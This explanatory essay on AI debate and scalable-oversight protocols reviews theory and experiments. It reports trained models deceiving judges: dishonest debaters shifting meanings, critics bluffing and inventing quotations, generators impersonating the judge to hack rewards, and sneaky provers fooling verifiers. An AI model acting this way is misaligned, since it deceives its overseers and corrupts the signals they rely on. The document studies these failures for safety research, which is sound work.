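Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other a wrong one, before a judge who didn't know the subject. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early debates were unreliable even when smart judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions or change the subject.

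The team then made the debaters pick one disputed claim and debate only that claim in the next round. Dishonest debaters could still avoid refutation by changing what their words meant. In a debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but it doesn't follow that the water spills. An increase in the water displaced by the ice and air together would cause a spill, but there is no such increase. The dishonest debater could wait until the opponent attacked a step, then choose the meaning that made that step true.

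Cross-examination stops the liar from waiting to choose which meaning it intended. Each debater can question a copy of its opponent that was saved when the opponent made a statement and has not seen the rest of the debate. If the copy says it meant only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it meant the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. The liar could answer at random, but the honest debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If the liar gives each meaning half the time, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten answers contradicts the meaning it needs. The liar loses to a truthful opponent whichever way it answers, so it does better to tell the truth.

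Cross-examination works only if a few questions can settle what a statement meant, and it may make training unstable. A dishonest debater must keep its copies' answers consistent with one another but unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and a team loses if its members play different moves. If one team always plays rock, the other can always play paper. If the members of a team each choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Copies of one model also change strategy together, so the teams never settle. Barnes and colleagues suspect that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium at all, in which case the claim that all its equilibria are honest would be true but would guarantee nothing.

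### Arguments too long for either debater to check

Cross-examination works against a liar that hides what it knows, but not against one that doesn't know where its own argument goes wrong.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob won because he could count the primes in each half of the range and see which of Alice's totals was false. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only over short intervals and must estimate over longer ones, except that they know the total for the whole range. Alice overstates that total by eight. Each time she splits the range, she divides the excess between the halves, and Bob's estimates are too rough for him to tell which half is false, so he has to choose at random. After ten splits there are 1,024 short intervals, of which about eight contain an error, so Bob ends at a false one less than 1% of the time. Barnes and colleagues give a general version of this example.

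Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives another example, in which a large number is the product of two primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime. The liar claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. At least one of these assertions is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Cross-examining copies of the liar doesn't help, because they all give the same answers.

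The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest arguments are often long too. The liar can raise the same objection to these, that there must be a flaw somewhere. If neither side can refute the other, the judge can do no better than toss a coin. *p* is then one half, and mutual lying is an equilibrium again.

Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes believed that without friction they must squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Barnes still couldn't find the flaw in the liar's argument, which used Bernoulli's principle about pressure and speed. A judge might well have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but judges were meant to decide debates by checking one small claim, because weighing two large arguments is much harder for someone who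 doesn't know the subject.

### Doubting an argument without finding its flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the second debater an easier task. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her case into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find a false one. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

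Here is a small version with a single breakdown. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false, and Bob gives the probability that it is true. The rules draw "true" or "false" at random with Bob's probability, and Alice gets 0.25 if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and lists her subclaims. Bob then gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the main claim. Alice gains half the change if it is in the direction she named, and loses half the change if it is in the other direction.
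3. Alice picks one subclaim and again says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. The judge checks the subclaim, which counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Alice gains or loses the full difference between this number and Bob's probability.

Suppose the main claim is true, and Alice supports it with three true subclaims, any two of which are enough. The table shows her average reward if she is honest.

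| What Bob does | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 100% to the claim and to each subclaim | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives 20% to the claim, then 100% to each subclaim | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Gives 20% to the claim, then 40% to each subclaim, consistently | 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Bob loses least by being honest. If he starts with a false probability, he has to correct it in step 2 or let the judge correct it in step 3, and a later correction counts more against him.

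Now suppose the claim is false, but Alice says it is true. She offers ten subclaims, all of which must hold, and exactly one is false, though neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%, because one of the ten must be false. His numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in the first two steps. If she then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She would have gained 0.25 by calling the claim false, so honesty is better for her even though Bob hasn't found the false subclaim.

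The same doubts can defeat a sound argument. Suppose the claim and all ten subclaims are true, but Bob gives the same probabilities as before. The judge now confirms whichever subclaim Alice picks, but Alice gains only 0.1. She would earn 0.25 by lying that the claim is false.

The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability. An argument is stable with constant *ρ* if doubting each subclaim by up to a small amount changes the conclusion's probability by at most *ρ* times that amount, however the doubts are combined. When any two of three true subclaims are enough, *ρ* is 1.5, so doubting each by 10% lowers the conclusion's probability by at most 15 percentage points. When all ten subclaims are needed, *ρ* is 10, and the same doubts can lower it to zero. The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds did, a critic would have to overturn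 a quarter of those to change the majority, so *ρ* is 4. Each step of the debate must count at least *ρ* times as much as the one before. In the small version above, each step counts twice as much as the one before, which is enough for the three-subclaim argument but not for the ten-subclaim one.

The original theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition by using the probability of each subclaim on its own instead of its probability given the others. Honest provers need stable arguments to win, but Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable. If Alice can support a true claim only with an unstable argument, the protocol will reject the claim.

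The revised theorem is a full-implementation result for approximate equilibria in which Alice commits first, because it covers all of them. Let *d* be the number of breakdowns and *ε* a small error rate. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim and her arguments must be stable, but each condition may fail on up to a fraction *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions. Each player's payoff must also be within that amount of its best. Alice then answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly. In the small version, with *ρ* = 2, *d* = 1 and *ε* = 0.01, the limit is 0.0025 and Alice is right on more than 95% of questions. With the same *ε*, but *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, the limit falls to about one part in 400,000. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that a training run had come that close to equilibrium.

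It is also unclear whether training can find Bob's strategy. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them, and after a limited number of adjustments she no longer can. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the right answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and bounds how much more computation he needs than Alice. That bound grows quickly with the number of subclaims. Going from three to ten multiplies it by about seven million, though a trained Bob might need much less computation.

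A developer could use Alice's average reward to check the outcome. In the small version, an average near 0.25 against a strong Bob means she is nearly always right. A lower average suggests she can't find stable arguments. But a lying Alice could also average about 0.25 against a weak Bob, so the developer would first need to know that Bob was playing well.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's designers, stresses that Alice must be able to answer her own subclaims. Otherwise, she could meet the stability condition artificially by rewriting a question as many overlapping mathematical claims that nobody can answer. Irving also thinks that later experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. If so, their good results are weak evidence that the problem is rare.

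### What the judge may presume

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that exactly one debater was being as truthful and helpful as possible. This makes judging easier, because a debater caught in a lie loses and the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on. The assumption may be false, but they argued that this doesn't change the best strategy. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time with a judge who assumes this, optimal play is honest, no matter how the judge rules when both debaters lie.

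The argument is sound when *p* is above one half. When obfuscation lowers *p* to one half, the presumption makes matters worse, because the judge takes the debaters' agreement on a lie as proof, when the judge might otherwise have remained unsure.

The presumption may also give debaters little help in learning to be honest. Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who reliably prefers complete honesty to lying might not reward a debater for lying somewhat less. A commenter replied that when both debaters lie, the judge will usually catch the more blatant liar first. Suppose that in each round the judge has a 10% chance of catching the more honest debater and a 20% chance of catching the other, and that the first debater to be caught in a round where the other is not loses. The more honest debater then wins 69% of the time, so training favours lying less, as long as the judge can catch the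 lies.

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Demski asked what happens when the judge believes that debate works. If training has gone well, the debater who answers first will usually give the true answer, leaving the second to defend a false one. A judge who knows this will discount the second debater's objections, which makes it easier for the first to lie.

Suppose the judge expects the first answer to be true 95% of the time. True answers attract a convincing objection 20% of the time, and false ones 80% of the time. After hearing such an objection, the judge should still give the first answer an 83% chance of being true and rule in its favour. The first debater can therefore lie without losing, so the rewards don't encourage it to be honest. If the judge learns from experience, it will trust first answers less as the lies increase, and will start to rule for the objector once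 more than 20% of first answers are false.

In Demski's example, two AI debaters can add up a long list of numbers, but the judge can't. The first debater says the sum is 92. The second says it is 91 and gives a sum for each half of the list. If the judge trusts the first debater, that debater has no reason to give details the other could attack. If the judge trusts neither, the sums for the halves are two more unsupported claims. Either way, the debaters gain nothing by breaking the sum down, although the argument for debate depends on them doing so.

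Paul Christiano answered that the judge should make presumptions about claims rather than debaters. If a claim goes unchallenged with *N* rounds left, the judge should assume its author could have defended it for *N* rounds. A debater who gives supporting claims then beats one who gives none, unless the opponent challenges one of those claims. A challenge starts a shorter debate about that claim alone, so a debate about a false sum eventually narrows to two numbers that the judge can add. The first debater can no longer win by giving 92 as the answer and refusing to explain it.

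Christiano acknowledged that this presumption is false early in training, when debaters miss obvious errors. How much a judge may infer from silence was still an open research question. Silence can also mislead a judge when the debaters are skilled. Barnes and colleagues note that a debater should concede an objection, even a wrong one, if contesting it would lower the debater's chance of winning. For example, an honest debater that would win 90% of the time after conceding should not contest an objection that it would defeat only 85% of the time. If the objection is wrong, a judge who treats the concession as an admission will draw a false conclusion.

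If the debaters answer simultaneously, neither answer deserves more trust. But two copies of the same network will often give the same answer, and then there is nothing to debate. Shah suggested discarding these cases and sampling again. Demski objected that the copies may agree long before they are right. Training that skips the questions they agree on does not correct the false answers they share.

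### Predicting what the judge will finally believe

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) replaces the two debaters with a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, the predictor estimates the probability a person will assign to "yes" after hearing all the arguments. The adversary then gives an argument, the predictor updates its estimate, and the adversary gets a larger reward the more the estimate changes. They repeat this until no argument changes the estimate. The developers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

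The proposal aims to remove the adversary's incentive to make false arguments. Suppose a false argument moves the prediction from 50% to 90%, and a second argument exposing the first would then move the prediction to 5%. Training scores the predictor on the person's final view, so the predictor should learn to account for the second argument as soon as the first is made. The false argument then no longer moves the prediction, and the adversary gains nothing by making it.

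The adversary must optimize only for the reward from its next argument. If it plans ahead, it can earn 0.40 by misleading the predictor with a false argument and another 0.85 by exposing the lie, compared with 0.45 for moving the prediction straight to 5%. This strategy works until the predictor learns to recognize the false argument. Hubinger would therefore train the predictor to help people check that neither model plans ahead, and would let the adversary cross-examine earlier copies of itself.

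Even if all this works, the predictor learns what the person will end up believing, which need not be true. Hubinger acknowledges that there may be deceptive equilibria, in which false arguments convince people more than true ones. A commenter added that the person must be able to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone, whereas a debate judge only has to decide which side is better on one disputed point. For example, if each argument can add only two numbers, a debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers needs about ten rounds, while market making needs about a thousand arguments.

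### Learning how an unknown judge decides

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) question whether the debaters should be opponents. Most theory assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in this model they have to learn it. The judge follows one of several possible rules, each of which determines the right answers. In each round, a proposer gives a yes-or-no answer to a question and argues for it, and a responder replies. The debaters then see the verdict but are never told the right answer.

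In the first example, the same question comes up in every round, and the proposer can use a good argument or a bad one. The good argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the responder does, while the bad one leads the judge to adopt whichever answer the responder names. The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses. A quarter of the time, it starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If the responder always agrees with the proposer, the judge then accepts the wrong answer forever. If the responder always disagrees, the proposer soon loses and tries something else, giving at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

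A responder that agrees with everything is optimal if strategies are judged by their worst-case performance. In the worst case, the proposer always has an irrefutable argument, so the responder loses every round whatever strategy it uses. Lechner and colleagues recommend minimising regret instead, which for the responder means not counting the rounds it couldn't have won. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Ordinary training should avoid producing a responder that always agrees anyway, because it rewards average wins, and such a responder would win more by starting to disagree.

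In the second example, low regret doesn't ensure correct answers either. Most of the questions have the answer "no" under every rule the judge might follow, but only one of two arguments proves it, and which one changes unpredictably from question to question. One special question has an unknown answer, and the judge always answers it correctly, whatever the debaters say. Cooperative debaters make at most one mistake, because they answer "no" to the ordinary questions whether or not they win, and learn the answer to the special one from the first verdict on it. An opposed proposer can't guarantee losing fewer than half its rounds, and one that does no worse than that may still give the wrong answer half the time.

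This shows that opposed debaters can learn badly and still meet the regret standard, but it doesn't show that they must learn badly. A proposer that gave the same answers as the cooperative pair and guessed its arguments would also meet the standard. The comparison also assumes that the cooperative debaters want to find the right answer. A designer who doesn't know the right answers can reward them only for the judge's verdict, and two debaters that share that reward could cooperate just as well to persuade the judge of something false.

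A judge's mistakes can also mislead debaters who cooperate. Suppose the best cooperative strategy would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, the number of mistakes can stay close to *k* in the long run. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some debate problems the number of mistakes must grow in proportion to *k* times *d*. For any problem with a finite *d*, they also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore leave the debaters wrong much more than 1% of the time, however long they train.

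## What have language models trained in these games settled into?

Researchers have trained language models in only a few oversight games, and the results don't neatly match the equilibria in the theory. In two debate experiments from 2026, the models that proposed answers became more accurate, while the models that criticised those answers learned to bluff. In a third, the models learned so little that they probably never reached an equilibrium.

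### A prover that barely changed

Guan and Hou trained models in prover-estimator debate, where one model breaks a claim into subclaims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They debated answers to questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. Larger models decided whether the final subclaim of each debate was true.

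In Guan and Hou's experiments, the prover's KL divergence from its starting model stayed almost flat, so its behaviour hardly changed. Its average reward was mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Their summary goes further, reporting that the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into uninformative equilibria, but they also remark that a frozen prover would probably have given similar results.

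Because the prover hadn't changed, it hadn't learned to exploit anyone, and the estimator had an almost fixed set of subclaims to learn from. The estimator was trained to minimise the squared error of its probabilities against truth labels from the larger models, so its task was close to ordinary supervised learning. It failed at this before strategy could matter much. A sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's guesses stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage.

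Training was also short. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only once every five, for a total of about 20 updates. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters lasted longer, but the estimator's errors still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts as likely causes, and the experiment can't distinguish these from a bad equilibrium. For future work, they propose first making the final verdicts reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then freezing it while the prover learns, and only then training both together. If learning broke down only at the last step, the interaction between the players would be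 the likely cause.

They call the prover the leader because the estimator updates five times as often. In theory, leading matters because the leader takes the follower's best reply into account. Here the prover's updates treated the estimator as fixed, and the estimator never came close to a best reply, so the order of play probably made no difference.

### Debaters whose skill carried over to another judge

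An earlier experiment on the same reading test had more success. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained copies of Llama-3-8B to debate before a fixed judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. The judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. For comparison, the researchers also trained "consultants", which had no opponent and argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time.

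After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that estimate is noisy, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches was repeated from their first. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but no more accurate as the consultants improved.

Since two copies of the same model argued opposite sides, the judge's accuracy measures *p*, the chance that the truth beats a lie. It was 77% for debate. If *p* were that high on every question, honesty would be the only equilibrium for debaters free to choose their answers. But 77% is an average, and on some questions the wrong answer may usually win. The models never chose which answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would lie on those questions.

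The debaters had mainly learned to present evidence. They don't seem to have won by refuting lies, which the original case for debate relies on. When the judge read consultants' speeches for both sides together, its accuracy was 75%, almost as high as for debate, though neither side had seen the other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side, where no reply was possible, worked as well as debates with two.

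Arnesen and colleagues then showed the same kinds of speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. This tests whether a model has learned arguments that work in general or tricks that work only on one judge. Debaters can't develop a private convention with a fixed judge, but they can still learn to exploit its quirks, and the training reward alone wouldn't reveal this. Across stages of training, the debaters' win rates with the training judge and with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants.

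This is good evidence that the debaters hadn't specialised in one judge, but a correlation doesn't show how much of the gain carried over to the other judge. If debaters from three stages of training won 30%, 50% and 70% of the time with one judge and 48%, 50% and 52% with the other, the correlation would be 1 even though most of the improvement disappeared. The consultants' win rates also varied less, between 36% and about 50%, which makes their correlation noisier. Since OpenAI built both judges, the two may share weaknesses that human judges don't have.

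### Accurate solutions and misleading critiques

The debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind experiment, could choose their own answers. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was both the generator, which solved a competition mathematics problem, and the critic, which commented on the solution. The judge, a weaker frozen model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. The researchers compared this with training on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training on the correct answers.

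| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | held steady |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | roughly level |

Without a critic, the generator learned to put comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it accepted more wrong answers. With a critic, the generator still took shortcuts but didn't develop the same tricks.

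The critic did not become honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps the generator had skipped and quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it behaved the same way as a critic instructed to attack them.

The rewards explain this. Suppose a solution is correct, the critic honestly concedes that it is, and seven of the judge's eight votes accept it. The critic earns 1/8. If it quibbles instead and turns one more vote, it earns 2/8. So whenever a quibble can win a vote, conceding is not the critic's best reply, and honest criticism of every solution is not an equilibrium under these rules. The generator, by contrast, can change its answer, and it gains by getting the answer right as long as the judge accepts right answers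 more often than wrong ones.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2026 experiment in which mathematical accuracy improved while a debater learned to exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the generator's accuracy kept rising.

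Accuracy can rise under such a judge because this kind of training compares several solutions to the same problem. A judge that accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones still gives correct solutions more reward on average. Training would stop favouring correct solutions only if the critic became so persuasive that the judge accepted both kinds at the same rate. The result comes from a single random seed, though, and the experimenters limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens on fairly easy problems. Some of the gain may have come from learning to work within that limit.

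The DeepMind run came close to that breakdown in early trials. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, models trained in debate learn to exploit the judge by default, but acknowledge that a short critique may not be able to explain a subtle error.

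A weaker judge made the critic more dishonest. When the judge could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply raised its accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. But the generator's replies were full of capital letters and accusations, so the debate did not become more honest.

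In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic on correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, so its dishonesty was not due to ignorance. But when they rewarded it for persuading the frozen judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too noisy or too reluctant to change its mind, in which case honesty would have earned the critic little reward.

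The experiment also gives some evidence about basins of attraction. In some runs, the researchers prompted the generator to give wrong answers, but training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the generator's accuracy recovered again, though the critic kept inventing errors to the end. So whether they started out honest or dishonest, generators learned to solve problems correctly and critics ended up inventing errors. However, a model can learn to ignore a prompt, and one that had learned to deceive through earlier training might not recover as easily.

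It is less clear that the players had reached an equilibrium. The researchers paired generators and critics saved at points up to 5% of the training run apart. After about 40% of the run, later versions stopped consistently beating earlier ones, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. But comparisons over such short intervals could miss a slow cycle, such as one in which a strategy returns after a third of the run. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep training stable, so the accuracy may have lasted longer partly because the models changed more slowly.

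### Provers and verifiers trained in rounds

In all these debates the judge was fixed. Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier too, in rounds, against a helpful prover and a sneaky one that tried to pass off wrong solutions as correct. According to Kim and Lee, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a prover trained only to get the answer right.

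In exchange for the lost accuracy, the game produced solutions that people could check. Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The prover trained only for correctness wrote longer and longer solutions until they were almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round, until they were as clear as those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. Since the contractors had taken no part in training, the prover and verifier can't have been relying mainly on a private convention. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to recognize as wrong, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

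Every round started with fresh copies of the models, and the only change was that the verifier also trained on solutions from the previous round's provers. This resembles what game theorists call fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of its opponents' past behaviour. The training would reach an equilibrium once new provers could find nothing that the verifier didn't already handle.

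The main training run had not reached an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues stopped each round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones, so every round ended with a verifier that could be fooled, though fooling it took more training each time. They also ran three attacks on each verifier, using new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. Verifiers with a hundredth resisted all three for 8,000 training steps in every round after the initial one. These larger verifiers may therefore have been near an equilibrium for provers with that much training, though a longer attack could still have succeeded.

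The outcome depended on the verifier's size and on the reward. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak, so training became unstable and produced poor, unclear solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust either, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. When the reward put correctness ahead of persuasion, the sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to succeed in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the two provers had adopted different styles, so the verifier could succeed by recognizing the style, without learning any mathematics.

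A verifier can also appear to have reached a bad equilibrium when the training method is the cause. Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers on checking computer programs, over eight rounds and with ten random seeds. In debate, the verifier drifted towards rejecting everything, much as it does in the proof-or-noise game. But a verifier trained alone drifted the same way, so the provers did not cause the drift. It came from training only on correct guesses, which reinforced an initial tendency to reject.

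### How to tell which equilibrium a run has reached

Rewards level off at an honest equilibrium, at a bad one, and when a model can't learn the task, so a plateau doesn't show that a run has reached an equilibrium. A developer can test for one by freezing one player and training a new opponent against it. If the new opponent does much better than the old one, the old one wasn't playing a best reply. Kirchner and colleagues ran this test on their verifiers. Pairing saved versions of the two players, as in the DeepMind experiment, takes less compute but tests each player only against opponents from the same run.

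A developer can also insert honest messages and measure the reward they bring. Suppose a run of the proof-or-noise game ends with the prover sending noise and the verifier rejecting everything the prover sends. The developer freezes the verifier and replaces the noise with valid proofs for the true claims, which make up 40% of the total. If the verifier accepts 30% of the proofs, the prover could have received a reward of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 instead of 0, so it hadn't learned to send them. If the verifier accepts none, the prover had nothing to gain by sending proofs, as in a babbling equilibrium.

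The next step is to let the verifier learn while the developer supplies proofs in, say, a quarter of the true cases. That is above the one-eighth threshold, so checking earns 0.65 and rejecting everything earns 0.60. If the verifier still doesn't learn to check, it is probably too weak to recognise a proof or learns too slowly to respond to the difference in reward. If it does learn, the developer can gradually withdraw the inserted proofs while the prover trains. If the prover then keeps sending proofs itself, the game has an honest equilibrium that the original run did not reach. If both players return to their old behaviour, the rewards may not support an honest equilibrium, or the prover may have learned too slowly to replace the inserted proofs.

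Inserting honest messages would also help with the debate experiments. In Guan and Hou's game, a developer could give the prover well-constructed subclaims written by a stronger model. If these received more reward from the same estimator than the prover's own subclaims, the prover failed because of its learning, not its incentives. In the DeepMind game, the developer could replace the critic's quibbles with honest concessions and measure how much reward the critic lost.

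Repeating training with different random seeds shows how much the outcome depends on chance, but ruling out a rare bad outcome takes many runs. The DeepMind researchers ran debate four times, with different word limits and prompts, and got similar results. Even if these count as four repeats of the same experiment, a different outcome that occurs half the time would have a one in sixteen chance of not appearing. Runs with different seeds also start from the same model, so they explore only a small region around it. To find other equilibria, a developer must change the starting behaviour too, for instance by first training the models to bluff.

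Swapping players between training runs is one way to check whether they reached an equilibrium. With a fixed judge and rewards that always add up to the same total, equilibria are interchangeable, so a generator from one run should win as often against another run's critic as against its own. A large difference would show that at least one pair wasn't at an equilibrium. Interchangeability isn't guaranteed when the judge is learned, and a pair that does well together but badly with players from other runs may have developed a convention that only they share.

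When all the players learn, freezing the judge helps to find the source of a failure. If the debaters become uninformative with a judge that is being trained, but not with a frozen copy of the model it started from, the judge's learning is the likely cause. If they become uninformative with both, the debaters or the rules make sense to check first.

If people are meant to rely on the debates, testing a trained debater with one new model as judge isn't enough. Carro and colleagues showed debates between models that hadn't been trained to debate to people and weaker models. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A trained debater that keeps its win rate with a second model as judge may therefore still win less often, or mislead, when a person is the judge.
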